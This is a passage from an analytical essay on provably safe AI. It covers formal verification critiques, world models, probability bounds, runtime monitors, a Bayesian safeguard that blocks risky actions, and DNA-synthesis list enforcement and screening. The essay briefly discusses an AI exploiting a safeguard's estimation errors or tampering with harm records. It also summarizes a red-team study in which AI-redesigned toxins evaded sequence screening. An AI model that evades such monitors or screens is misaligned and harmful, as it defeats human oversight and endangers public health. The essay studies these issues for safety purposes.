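Computer scientists and philosophers had made several of these objections about ordinary programs decades earlier. The best-known critique was De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's 1979 paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, discuss it and use it, but that nobody does this with the long, tedious proof that a program is correct, so such proofs could not earn the same trust. They added that real programs keep changing and have complicated specifications, which makes verification hard to justify. They accepted proofs of short algorithms but did not believe that many small proofs would add up to a proof of a large system. In an earlier version of the paper, they called program verification "bound to fail in its primary purpose".

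The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). In a note on the letter, he says the paper made some excellent observations but presented a false choice between sensible engineering that ignores verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted, though he admits there were quite a few of them.

Proof assistants have since weakened the argument that proofs need readers, because a small kernel can check a proof that no person would read. But people still have to read and discuss the specification, and the complexity of specifications was one of the 1979 objections.

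Omohundro blames the paper for setting computer science back by decades. In *Letter to the Editor*, Pomerantz (1979), a manager of business computing, thanked the journal for the paper, saying it explained why there was no need to look for formal proofs of the company's programs. One letter is weak evidence that the paper caused a delay of decades, and the cost of the proofs could explain much of the delay. The paper still divided opinion forty years later. In *a polemical overreach*, Lipton (2019) reports that a colleague of the editor Harry Lewis wanted it left out of a collection of classic papers. Lewis also observed that verification had by then become common in hardware design.

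*The Limits of Correctness* (1985), by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, makes an objection closer to Dickson's. A program relies on a model of the world, and a proof can show at most that the program is right according to the model, not that the model fits the world in which the computer acts. In Smith's example, an American early-warning radar in Greenland detected the rising moon in October 1960 and reported a massive Soviet missile attack. A proof that its software met the specification would not have prevented the alarm if the specification had left out the moon.

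In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer went further and argued that program verification is impossible in principle. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) summarizes his argument that a running program is stored in a physical computer's memory and is not a mathematical object, so theorems about the abstract program can't guarantee what the physical one will do. In Fetzer's view, anyone who thinks they can has confused two kinds of knowledge.

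Paulson replies that physicists also prove theorems about mathematical models, then use the models to make predictions, which they check. Newton's laws are wrong about electrons and black holes but accurate enough to land people on the moon. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument refutes only the claim that verification makes testing unnecessary. Paulson also doubts that testing alone would be enough, because computers fail less predictably than cars. A program that usually works well might still fail catastrophically under one very specific, seemingly harmless condition.

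The same reply works against Smith, except that improving a model through its failures is acceptable only if people survive them. After the false alarm of 1960, engineers could add the moon to their model because officers had doubted the warning and nobody had launched a counterattack.

Dickson's claim that proofs concern symbols is essentially the point Smith and Fetzer made. Dickson adds an account of how far current models fall short for particular threats, and this account depends on the evidence about each threat.

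### The argument from precedent

A proof that drones cannot crash would be worth a great deal of money even without AI. Dickson reasons that if these proofs were remotely practical, several examples would come to mind. None do, so engineers should be skeptical of anyone who promises such proofs.

Omohundro accepts that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles, but he attributes that rarity mostly to cost. Proofs took expert labor, while testing was cheap and worked well enough when nobody was attacking the system, since programmers could fix errors as they appeared. Chipmakers, who cannot easily fix a chip after they have sold it, use formal methods more, as one would expect if cost were the main obstacle. Kleppmann, who says formal verification has been a fringe pursuit for decades, likewise expects AI to bring it into the mainstream. But a participant in the debate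 with experience of chip design noted that engineers can formally verify only small parts of a chip design, even though they have strong incentives and deal only with ones and zeros.

Omohundro's other answer is that engineers can design systems to be provable. Turing's result rules out a tool that settles every question about every program, but engineers only have to verify the programs they choose to write. They can also design machines to make proofs easier. If an infusion pump's reservoir holds no more than a safe total dose, engineers can prove, without analyzing the software, that the pump won't exceed that dose, because it can't deliver more fluid than it contains.

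This is a good answer where engineers control the whole system, but another participant, who favors code that comes with proofs, pointed out that it helps much less with the system's surroundings. A programmer might prove that a program always meets its specification. Proving that it never harms anything else would mean ruling out, for example, an innocent series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody's database server. That proof would need a description of every system the program might affect. Human biology is harder still, because people did not design it and have no complete description of it. In the pump example, the reservoir limits the dose, but someone still has to find out what dose is safe for the patient.

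Omohundro also cites bridges, which stay up because engineers follow design rules, and suggests a proof could show that a design obeys those rules. A critic objected that the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still succeed. The bridge example therefore doesn't establish much about a hostile AI, which is the case Omohundro wants proofs for.

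So the argument from precedent is weak against proofs about software and simple machines, since the amount of work they take can explain why there are so few. It is much stronger against proofs about what a virus does to a body or a message does to voters, because these require models we don't have, and making proofs easier to produce would not supply them.

### Matters of principle and matters of cost

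Dickson presents all five limitations as practical barriers in the near term. Some of them contain a part that no budget could remove:

| Limitation | Matter of principle | Matter of cost or knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs concern symbols | No proof can show that a model matches the world | How accurate the model is, and for how long |
| Threats are too complex to model | Some harms, such as misinformation, may have no agreed definition | Knowledge of biology; computing power |
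| Initial data are missing | In chaotic systems, tiny measurement errors eventually ruin predictions | Better sensors; designs that need less data |
| AI help comes too late | None; this is a forecast | How soon AI can build models as well as proofs |
| Proofs do not travel with machines | A proof cannot identify the physical machine it describes | Inspections and hardware that reveals tampering |

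The arguments from principle that Smith and Fetzer defended rule out unconditional guarantees about the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro came close to promising such a guarantee when they told anyone who wants to be sure that an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" to require proof. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for guarantees relative to a world model, which these arguments do not refute. To argue against this weaker kind of guarantee, Dickson has to rely on the practical obstacles, above all the claim that models of the relevant parts of the world will remain too inaccurate to support a useful proof.

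## Can an inexact model of the world support a guarantee?

Dickson assumes that a safety proof needs precise predictions. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that predictions can be vague as long as they are true. In the 2025 reply to critics, Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a system's temperature is below 50. If that is correct, and the system is safe at every temperature below 50, nobody needs to know the exact temperature.

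This is why Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to be sound overapproximations where feasible. Call one complete history of a system a behavior, such as the water level in a tank minute by minute. Let R be the set of behaviors the real system can show, M the set the model allows, and S the set that meets the specification. Then:

If R ⊆ M and M ⊆ S, then R ⊆ S.

If every real behavior (R) is among the model's behaviors (M), and all of those satisfy the specification (S), then every real behavior satisfies it too. A verifier can prove that M lies inside S, because both are mathematical objects. But the claim that R lies inside M is about the world, so people have to support it with measurements and experience rather than proof.

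The argument works for properties that every behavior must have, such as never overflowing, but not for claims that something can happen. If a fire pump can start in the model, it doesn't follow that the real pump can, because the model may allow behaviors that are impossible in reality.

Comparing whole histories is impractical, so engineers compare single steps. Dalrymple and colleagues call a simplified model a sound abstraction of a detailed one if, roughly, it allows a matching move for every move the detailed model can make between states. If the starting states also match, every history of the detailed model has a counterpart in the simplified one, however long it runs. People can prove this about two models, such as the equations of fluid flow and a simple model of a tank, but they still need evidence that the equations describe real water.

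### A tank with an uncertain inflow

Suppose a 1,000-liter tank must not overflow in the next hour. Its gauge is crude, so the operators know only that it now holds between 300 and 350 liters. Water enters at a rate that varies unpredictably between 6 and 10 liters a minute, and none leaves. After an hour, the tank will hold between 660 liters (300 + 6 × 60) and 950 liters (350 + 10 × 60), so it will not overflow. This guarantee is as good as one from a perfect model, even though the range of possible final levels is 290 liters wide.

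Now suppose the engineers measured the inflow during a dry month, and a storm raises it to 12 liters a minute. A tank that started with 350 liters overflows after about 54 minutes. The proof contains no mistake, but the inflow range was too narrow, so the model did not include the tank's real behavior.

To allow for a burst water main, the engineers could widen the range to between 0 and 50 liters a minute. The model would then show only that at most 3,350 liters will have gone into the tank, which is true but doesn't rule out an overflow.

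The two sides disagree about whether, for the threats that matter, any model is broad enough to contain reality and narrow enough to exclude harm. Hatfield-Dodds finds it laughable to claim that such models are feasible. Simplifying a model does not necessarily help. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model can be easier to verify but may predict less accurately, and a sound model has to make up for lost accuracy by predicting wider ranges.

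The tank example shows that the answer depends partly on design, though it can't settle the disagreement. Suppose the engineers add a drain that removes at least 60 liters a minute and a gauge that takes a reading every minute, accurate to within 20 liters. A controller opens the drain whenever the reading is 800 or more. If the reading is below 800, the tank holds less than 820 liters, and even at 50 liters a minute it can't pass 870 before the next reading. If the reading is 800 or more, water leaves faster than it arrives. So the level never passes 870 liters, even with the wide range and no time limit. But the engineers have to pay for a large drain and assume that nothing blocks it.

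### Bounds on probability

Dickson's essay mainly disputes the idea of a guarantee of no failures at all. In the debate over the essay, Agustín Martinez-Suñé replied that the approach does not depend on such a guarantee, because a proved bound on the probability of harm also counts as one.

Ranges work for probabilities too. Suppose the chance of a storm on a given day is between 10% and 30%, and the chance that debris blocks the drain during a storm is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The tank overflows only if both happen. The model is now a set of probability distributions, one for each combination of values. The worst of them gives a daily risk of 0.3 × 0.001, or 3 in 10,000. If the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the true risk is no higher than that:

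P\*(harm) ≤ the maximum of P(harm) over all P in the set, provided that the set contains the true distribution P\*.

Mathematicians call this approach imprecise probability. Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition of a world model allows it, because the model may return a set of probability distributions for each state and action.

Averaging over the set by taking the midpoints of the two ranges would give a lower risk, about 1.1 in 10,000, which is almost three times too low if the worst case is true. A set of distributions also works for events that have no meaningful probability, such as an attacker's next move. The model can include every available move, and the bound then covers the most damaging one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behavior in a similar way where an accurate model would be too complex to audit.

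Dickson answered that probability bounds do little against the worst threats unless they are close to zero, since a DNA synthesis machine that produces a bioweapon 1% of the time is unacceptable. He also thought that a guarantee with 50% confidence would take nearly as much modeling as one close to 100%, and invited counterexamples. Dickson is right about how small the bound must be for a catastrophe, but the claim about modeling effort is not true in general. The tank's bound needed only two ranges and a multiplication, with no simulation of a storm. Weather records can supply such ranges for storms, but there are no comparable records for a new virus.

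### The chance that the model is wrong

Let b be the proved bound on the probability of harm, and let d be the probability that reality falls outside the model. Harm can happen while the model holds, with probability at most b, or while it does not, with probability at most d. So:

P(harm) ≤ b + d

If b is one in a million and d is 1%, the total is 1.0001%. A better proof that lowers b to one in a billion only reduces the total to 1.0000001%. More work on the proof achieves almost nothing until people are far more certain about the model.

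Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the safety problem, and d measures the part that has moved. But d is itself an estimate, subject to the same arithmetic that limits testing. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of departures from the model is below one in a million, engineers would need about 3 million independent observations, all consistent with the model. The model-based approach therefore still relies on testing, but engineers test the model's assumptions. This can be an advantage, since a flow meter can check the inflow thousands of times a day before anyone connects an AI to the tank.

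The sum is an upper limit, and the true risk may be much lower. For example, an inflow of 10.5 liters a minute violates the tank model but does not cause an overflow within the hour. With an adversary, the true risk is closer to the limit, because the adversary would look for departures from the model that do cause harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models can be wrong, and give a formula for how the risk of error accumulates. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a second and ε at 1 in 100,000, this lower bound is 96% for an hour but only 42% for a day. The drop is one reason to certify a controller for short periods.

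They also argue that if AI can be dangerous, accurate models must be possible, because a dangerous AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. But a guarantee needs a model that covers every plan an attacker could choose, while the attacker's own model has to be accurate only for the plan it does choose. People might also be unable to audit the AI's model.

Their last reply is that any safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to write them down, but doing so does not make them more likely to be true.

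### Missing data about the starting point

In a footnote that Dickson quotes, Dalrymple and colleagues conceded that even a perfect model of physics could not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that physics does not imply. They proposed to infer these facts from data and allow for the remaining uncertainty, but Dickson complained that they did not explain how.

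The guarantee for the tank needed only a range for the starting level, 300 to 350 liters, because an uncertainty of 50 liters at the start adds only 50 liters to the uncertainty an hour later. In a chaotic system, however, small differences grow exponentially. If the uncertainty doubled every minute, one milliliter would become more than 1,000 liters in 20 minutes. The model would still be sound, but its guarantee would soon rule nothing out.

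Omohundro pointed out that one can sometimes prove what a system will never do without following its motion. His example was a weight on a frictionless spring. If the weight has mass m, speed v and distance x from its resting point, and k is the stiffness of the spring, its total energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The energy stays constant, and neither term can be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 100 newtons per meter and an energy of at most 2 joules, the weight never moves more than 20 centimeters from its resting point. This holds for any starting position and speed that keep the energy within 2 joules.

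A critic doubted that such neat simplifications exist for complex cognitive systems built from neural networks. In the revised thesis for ARIA's program, Ammann proposes using AI to search for similar shortcuts. One example is a Lyapunov function, which plays a role like energy's for more complicated systems. Like other proof certificates, it is much easier to check than to find. AI search could extend proofs to systems too complicated for people to analyze by hand, such as a power grid controlled by a neural network. The proof would still apply only to the model, so it would not reduce the chance that the model is wrong.

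### Physics as a foundation

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark asks that harm be impossible according to the laws of physics. Omohundro argued in the debate with Dickson that people know those laws well enough. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who holds that the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. The claim covers energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, far more than the energy of a chemical bond, which is under 10 electronvolts.

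A critic offered to bet against this at high odds. The critic argued that nobody can calculate most everyday phenomena from the fundamental theory, so a conflict between the theory and those phenomena could go unnoticed. Engineers use separate approximations for optical fibers, friction and semiconductors, and base many of them on measurements rather than deeper laws. They also overbuild to absorb effects they can't model well.

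Another participant, who had worked on molecular simulation, defended Carroll's claim. This participant expected that the known laws of physics would give the right freezing point for water if computing power were unlimited. But today's supercomputers can apparently simulate only about two protons or neutrons starting from quarks, and an oxygen nucleus contains 16. The same participant thought the critic was probably right about formal verification.

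Even well-understood physics can invalidate a guarantee if the model leaves it out, so Carroll's claim, though plausible, doesn't answer Dickson's objection. For example, physicists understand the cosmic rays that can alter a computer's memory, but the seL4 proofs do not cover them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

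Dalrymple and colleagues consider it a very ambitious goal to build a world model with a proof that it soundly simplifies physics, and they expect this to take immense computation. To reduce the computation, they suggest building the model in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. The specification would also have to require the system to stay within the conditions where current theories are accurate.

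Ammann gives a more modest example, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, and Ammann reports that this was good enough to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from real rubber. The robot shows that a crude model can support good performance in a game, where failure is less serious than in most of the cases at issue here. A guarantee would also need a limit on the model's error.

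### Does a real guarantee need a monitor?

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a real guarantee would make runtime monitors pointless. That is a fair objection to unconditional guarantees, such as a promise that harm is physically impossible. It does not apply to the tank's guarantee, which holds only if the inflow stays within a limit, because a flow meter can check that condition. The objection still shows that the word "guarantee" can mislead. One researcher who works on guaranteed safe AI considers the word a misnomer if the approach is only one layer of defense among several.

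The value of a monitor depends on how often it fails when people need it. Let m be the probability that, when the model is wrong, the monitor misses the problem or reacts too late. If a timely alarm always leads to a safe state, then:

P(harm) ≤ b + d × m

If the model has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the monitor has a 5% chance of failing when it is, the monitor cuts the added risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000.

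A monitor needs time to act. Suppose the original tank, without the drain, holds 850 liters when a surge begins. At 30 liters a minute, it will overflow in five minutes, but at 100 it will overflow in 90 seconds. A monitor that takes two minutes to close the inlet prevents the slower overflow but not the faster one. It can guarantee that the tank won't overflow only if surges stay below 75 liters a minute. This is a weaker assumption than the original limit of 10, but it still needs evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues have a similar plan for self-driving cars, in which the backup system would have a world model with weaker assumptions and a smaller set of safety rules.

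Errors in probabilities are harder to detect. If the drain in the model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking each day, a single blockage does not contradict the model. Three blockages in 100 days would be strong evidence against it, but the tank may already have overflowed by then. Under the model, the chance of at least three blockages in that time is at most about 1 in 6,000 if the days are independent.

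A monitor that compares predictions with observations is least useful when the damage happens before there is any evidence of it. For example, a dangerous virus could leave a laboratory long before anyone fell ill, so the monitor would raise the alarm too late.

### Learning the bound from data

In the tank example, people chose the ranges. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask whether a machine-learning system could instead work out from data which models are plausible enough to consider. The system would estimate the risk of each action before an AI takes it, and block the action if the risk might be too high.

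Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the others can outweigh the correct member. If it always adopts the most alarming prediction, it will never underestimate the risk, but one member with an absurd theory could block everything. They therefore consider only the theories that are still plausible and adopt the most alarming prediction among them.

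To measure plausibility, they use Bayesian inference. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and the system raises or lowers it according to how well the theory predicts the data. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities in that order. A theory stays in the plausible set if its own probability is at least a fraction α of the running total. Here is an invented example with four theories:

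| Theory | Probability given the data | Share of running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 20% | 22% | 2% |
| C | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| D | 1% | 1% | 90% |

If α is 5%, the system drops theory D and takes the highest remaining prediction, 10%, as its bound. The weighted average of all four predictions is about 2.3%. A safeguard that blocks actions with a risk above 5% would block this action if it used the bound, but allow it if it used the average.

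Bengio and colleagues prove that, with 95% probability, the bound is never too low if α is less than 5% of the true theory's prior probability. If that prior is 1 in 1,000, α must be below 0.00005. Theory D then stays in the set, and the bound rises from 10% to 90%. A cautious designer has to choose a very small α because nobody knows which theory is true, and so what its prior is.

The proof also assumes that the list of theories is countable and includes the true theory, with a prior above zero. This is the same empirical condition as before, that reality is among the model's possibilities. A simpler version of the result, for independent observations, needs no α. It guarantees a valid bound after enough data but does not specify how much is enough. If the true theory is missing, independent data will favor the theories that predict them best, and these could still be wrong about a kind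 of harm that has never occurred.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with 10 levers. The payouts depended on a hidden list of 10 yes-or-no values, which gave 1,024 possible theories. If a payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the round ended, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. They ran 10,000 rounds of up to 25 pulls for each version of the safeguard.

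With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and the machine often exploded. In between, it performed about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The true theory was always on the list, with a prior of 1 in 1,024, so only extremely cautious settings, with α below about 0.00005, gave a 95% guarantee.

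The test also shows how small risks add up over many actions. Even a safeguard that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions with that risk carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

One result concerns an AI that tampers with the records of harm. The theory that the data show actual harm and the theory that they show only recorded harm make the same predictions while the recording system works, so the data can't distinguish them. A sufficiently small α is likely to keep both theories in the plausible set. If tampering is harmful under the theory about actual harm, the safeguard can block the first attempt at it.

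Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, starting with how to limit excessive caution. Full theories of the world will generally be too large to compute with, and a neural network that estimates the probabilities will make mistakes. An AI that proposes actions might learn to exploit those mistakes, and the bound would then fail against the kind of adversary it is meant to stop.

### The lack of a physical demonstration

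The program Ammann now directs originally made its success depend on showing that its gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain." The revised thesis of May 2026 reports no completed demonstration of a certified world model for a physical system. It postpones work on energy, transport and medical devices until the tools mature, and the program is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA has meanwhile funded a good deal of theory. According to its *Funded projects*, teams of mathematicians and computer scientists are developing languages for sound overapproximations of many kinds of systems. They intend to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of these languages. Engineers could use such a language to state that a tank's inflow lies between 6 and 10 liters a minute and work out the consequences, but they would still have to measure the inflow.

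Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers have built adequate world models by hand for some airplane and self-driving car controllers, in settings where the engineers know or can control the operating environment. They doubt that people can build accurate enough models entirely by hand for systems that interact directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, and they expect machine learning to do part of the modeling.

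## DNA synthesis: proving a sequence harmless or proving a machine obeys a list

How good a world model must be depends on what people want to prove with it. In the debate over DNA synthesis, the two sides often have different properties in mind.

A DNA synthesizer builds DNA from a typed sequence of the four letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the chemical units called nucleotides. Biologists order synthetic DNA from specialist companies or make it in their own laboratories on benchtop machines. A guarantee could be about the sequence, the order or the machine:

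| Property | Claim | What a proof would have to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | This sequence will not harm people | Human biology, and what people might do with the sequence |
| No known match | This order does not resemble any known hazard | A database of hazards and a definition of resemblance |
| List obedience | This machine makes only sequences on an approved list | The machine and its software |

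Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds argue that nobody can prove a DNA sequence harmless. Omohundro defends a different goal, proving that a synthesis machine obeys a list. Companies that screen their orders look for matches to known harmful sequences, and they don't prove anything.

### Proving a sequence harmless

Dalrymple and colleagues give DNA synthesis as one of their examples of guaranteed safe AI (Example 4.7). Their specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health, and to accept sequences with beneficial uses. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. An AI system then verifies, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a conservative bound.

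The two parts conflict for any sequence that has legitimate and harmful uses. A viral gene might be useful to a vaccine developer and to someone who wants to make the virus, so the system would have to both accept and reject it. The bound on risk avoids this conflict by allowing some risk, but the model then has to predict what buyers will do, which it can't do from a description of the molecule alone.

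Dickson objects that even the biology is far beyond current science. He cites a 20-minute simulation of one minimal cell. Simulating the body's 36 trillion cells for a year, which contains 26,280 such periods, would take about 10¹⁸ times as much work, even if human cells were equally simple. Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists don't know what all the DNA in humans is, and estimates that about 40% of the RNA is unknown.

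In the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues also list an easier task, building a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which they say needs no complex specification or world model. A critic who has read Example 4.7 and a supporter who has read about the easier task can therefore disagree about whether "provably safe DNA synthesis" is feasible without disagreeing about any fact.

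### A test for viral entry

Ammann's reply to Dickson defends a proof of harmlessness, at least for viruses. Predicting how often a patient will cough would require Dickson's full simulation, but guaranteeing that a virus won't infect anyone requires much less. A virus has to enter human cells to infect a person. Ammann would pair every protein that the virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the viral protein could help the virus enter. Each model would cover only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometers. If no pair allows entry, the virus is safe by this test.

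This test is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it may reject harmless viruses but never passes an infectious one. It would also save an enormous amount of computation. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds of surface protein, there would be 90,000 pairs to model, each vastly smaller than a human body.

The test is sound only if the models never miss a way for a virus to enter human cells. Software that usually predicts correctly whether two proteins interact provides only an estimate. A guarantee would need a proved limit on the software's errors, which Ammann does not supply. Checking pairs of proteins may also be too narrow. Influenza viruses, for example, attach to sugars on the cell surface, which a model containing only proteins would leave out. Viruses also mutate, so one that cannot enter human cells today may later evolve the ability to do so.

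Even a perfect test for viral entry would cover only part of the specification in Example 4.7. It would miss toxins, which can poison people without any virus, and bacteria, many of which cause disease without entering cells. It would not protect crops or livestock. Dickson's examples of harm also include a sequence that someone inserts directly into the DNA of a human cell, which involves no viral entry. Each of these harms would need its own test and an argument that the test misses nothing.

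The test would also rule out many medical products. Ammann concedes that it would reject some helpful gene therapies, many of which use modified viruses to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. A strict version would also reject several COVID-19 vaccines, because they contain instructions for the protein that the coronavirus uses to enter cells. A cruder version that rejected the gene for anything that binds to a protein on the surface of human cells would reject the insulin gene, because insulin works by binding to such a protein.

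Ammann recognizes that binding is too broad a criterion and suggests a way to relax it. For each protein that might help a virus enter cells, researchers would look for an antibody that neutralizes it. Synthesis would be forbidden only where they could not find one. Clinics could make the antibodies on site, and a monitoring network would check environmental samples for the threatening sequences. Ammann calls the whole system a "civilisational immune system" and says it is too hard to build with current capabilities.

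That plan would let more useful sequences through, but it changes the guarantee from "a permitted virus cannot infect anyone" to "people could treat the infection." Treatment would depend on how quickly the network detects the infection, how many doses clinics can make and whether patients get them in time. The viral-entry test could still be useful, because a model much smaller than a full simulation could in principle exclude one important kind of harm. But nobody has yet shown that the smaller model is sound, and it would wrongly flag some products that save lives.

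### A machine that obeys a list

Omohundro has said that he and Tegmark assumed a body such as a biosafety board would keep a list of approved sequences, and that they never proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe. The machine would only have to reject any sequence not on the list, even if an AI tried to make it synthesize one.

The misunderstanding comes partly from the 2023 paper. Its requirement that synthesis machines have a proof of safety before they operate could mean that they check orders against an approved list. But the paper also requires a design AI to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans", which is harder to reconcile with a list because a new design would not be on one. Hatfield-Dodds's estimate that the proposal needs a thousand years of progress in microbiology is a reasonable objection to the second requirement, but it doesn't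 apply to a machine that compares an order with a list.

List obedience is easy to state formally. Let L(t) be the set of approved sequences at time t. Then, for every sequence s and every time t:

If the machine makes s at time t, then s ∈ L(t).

The formula contains no biology. A machine that never makes anything also satisfies it, just as a pump that always outputs 0 never exceeds its limit. A buyer would therefore want a second property, that the machine makes the approved sequences it receives.

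A machine does not have to store the whole list. In the debate with Dickson, Omohundro suggested that a governing body could sign each approved sequence cryptographically. The board would use a secret key to compute a signature from the sequence, and the machine would check the signature with a matching public key. If someone changed a single letter, the signature would no longer be valid. The property to prove about the controller is then:

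If the controller starts to make s at time t, it has received a valid signature for s that has not expired by time t.

Signatures expire because the board may change its mind. If signatures last 30 days and the board learns that a sequence is dangerous, a machine without a network connection could go on making it for up to 30 days. A shorter period reduces this risk but forces laboratories to renew approvals more often.

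A proof about the controller is within reach of existing methods, because it concerns a program that checks a signature and then either starts a job or doesn't. To get from there to the conclusion that the machine's products are harmless, one needs several more steps:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The controller starts only jobs with valid signatures | A formal proof about the software |
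| The software in the proof is running on this machine, unaltered | Inspection and tamper resistance |
| Only the board could have produced the signatures | A secret that nobody has stolen, and mathematics that nobody has broken |
| The board meant to approve these sequences | The board's procedures |
| The approved sequences are harmless | Biological evidence and judgment |
| The machine makes the sequence that the controller orders | Measurements of the machine's chemistry |

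The signatures' security generally rests on the unproven assumption that certain calculations are too hard for an attacker. Omohundro himself warns that cryptography of this kind has an unknown vulnerability to powerful AI. Anyone who stole a secret key could also approve any sequence on every machine that accepts that key. The board could reduce this risk by requiring signatures from several people who keep their keys in different places.

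The last row of the table means that the original formula is too strong for a physical machine. If the chemistry had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each letter wrong, only about 37% of 1,000-letter molecules would be perfect (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and most would have sequences that are not on the list. Random errors are unlikely to turn a harmless sequence into a dangerous one, but proving that they never do would require proving the resulting sequences harmless. The formal guarantee should therefore cover the commands the controller sends, with measurements to show how closely the products follow them.

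The public benefit also depends on how many manufacturers make their machines obey a list, because a customer whose order one machine rejects may be able to use another machine or supplier. Omohundro compares these machines to high-risk laboratories, where committees already have to approve work that might harm people. He wants machines on the open market to be controlled at least as strictly, but a law would have to require this, because a proof about one manufacturer's machine doesn't affect what its competitors sell.

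### Sequences that no list contains

An approved list suits a factory that makes the same few products every day, but it works much less well for research, where biologists often order a sequence because nobody has made it before.

No board could approve in advance every DNA sequence that researchers might need, because there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of just 50 letters. A gene of 900 letters has 2,700 variants that differ from it in one letter and about 3.6 million that differ in two, and a researcher looking for the best-performing version of an enzyme may need any of them. AI protein design produces new sequences, and some experimental cancer vaccines have a different sequence for each patient.

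The board would have to approve new sequences as people requested them. If laboratories submitted a million a year and each took an hour to review, the board would need about 500 full-time reviewers. Omohundro allows for both a government database of safe sequences and approvals by a committee that oversees new research. But the reviewers would have to judge whether an unstudied sequence is dangerous, and Omohundro's list was supposed to let the machine work without making that judgment.

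A board could save time by approving a rule, such as one that allows every variant of a gene with no more than two changes, instead of individual sequences. The machine could enforce this rule as strictly as a list. Someone would still have to show that none of the 3.6 million variants is harmful, because small changes can sometimes alter what a protein does.

Research would be easier if the machine accepted everything except known hazards. The property to check would then be that an order matches no known hazard, which is roughly what suppliers check today.

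### Checking orders for known hazards

Screening software compares an order with databases of known sequences. If it finds a match with a dangerous pathogen or toxin, someone has to decide whether the match matters. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, US guidance from 2010 relied on the single best match. Members of an industry consortium, the IGSC, instead had a person assess the full list of matches.

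Checking a sequence against a list doesn't establish whether it is harmful. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 US framework let suppliers exempt sequences that met its definition of a hazard but posed no known risk of disease or poisoning. A harmful sequence may also produce no match. According to an expert comment published by the Science Media Centre, the software looks for known proteins of concern, and predicting new ones remains a significant challenge.

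In the most prominent test of this weakness, published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues used AI protein-design software to alter proteins of concern and checked whether screening tools would detect the altered versions. They worked with four commercial DNA synthesis companies, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page by co-author Eric Horvitz. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that thousands of the altered versions went undetected. Jacob Beal, another co-author, told The Tech (2025) that one tool caught almost none of 10,000 versions of a single toxin.

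The researchers then patched the software. In a second trial, the patched tools missed 3% of the sequences the team considered most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec. These were computer predictions, so it is unclear how the proteins would behave in reality. Some of the missed sequences might not work at all, in which case 3% overstates the danger. The figure also applies only to this set of AI-altered proteins, so it is weak evidence of how often the tools miss ordinary hazards.

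In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) reports better results from a follow-up test of four patched tools on shorter sequences. Two of the tools reliably detected hazards as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, which was better than the US framework's standard, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz still calls for new approaches to screening because AI design tools continue to advance.

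Formal verification would not have prevented the original failure. Engineers could prove that a screening program flags every order whose similarity to a database entry exceeds a certain threshold, which would rule out bugs that make it skip an entry or stop halfway through an order. But the tools in the 2025 study had not been designed to detect engineered sequences, so even with a proof that they worked as designed, they could still have missed thousands of them. The researchers found this flaw in the specification by testing.

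One alternative is to check where a sequence came from. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A supplier could tell from a watermark that a particular design system had produced a sequence, and might then rely on that system's safeguards. The watermark would not show that the sequence was harmless, and the supplier could infer little from its absence, since natural sequences have no watermark either.

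### What a small miss rate adds up to

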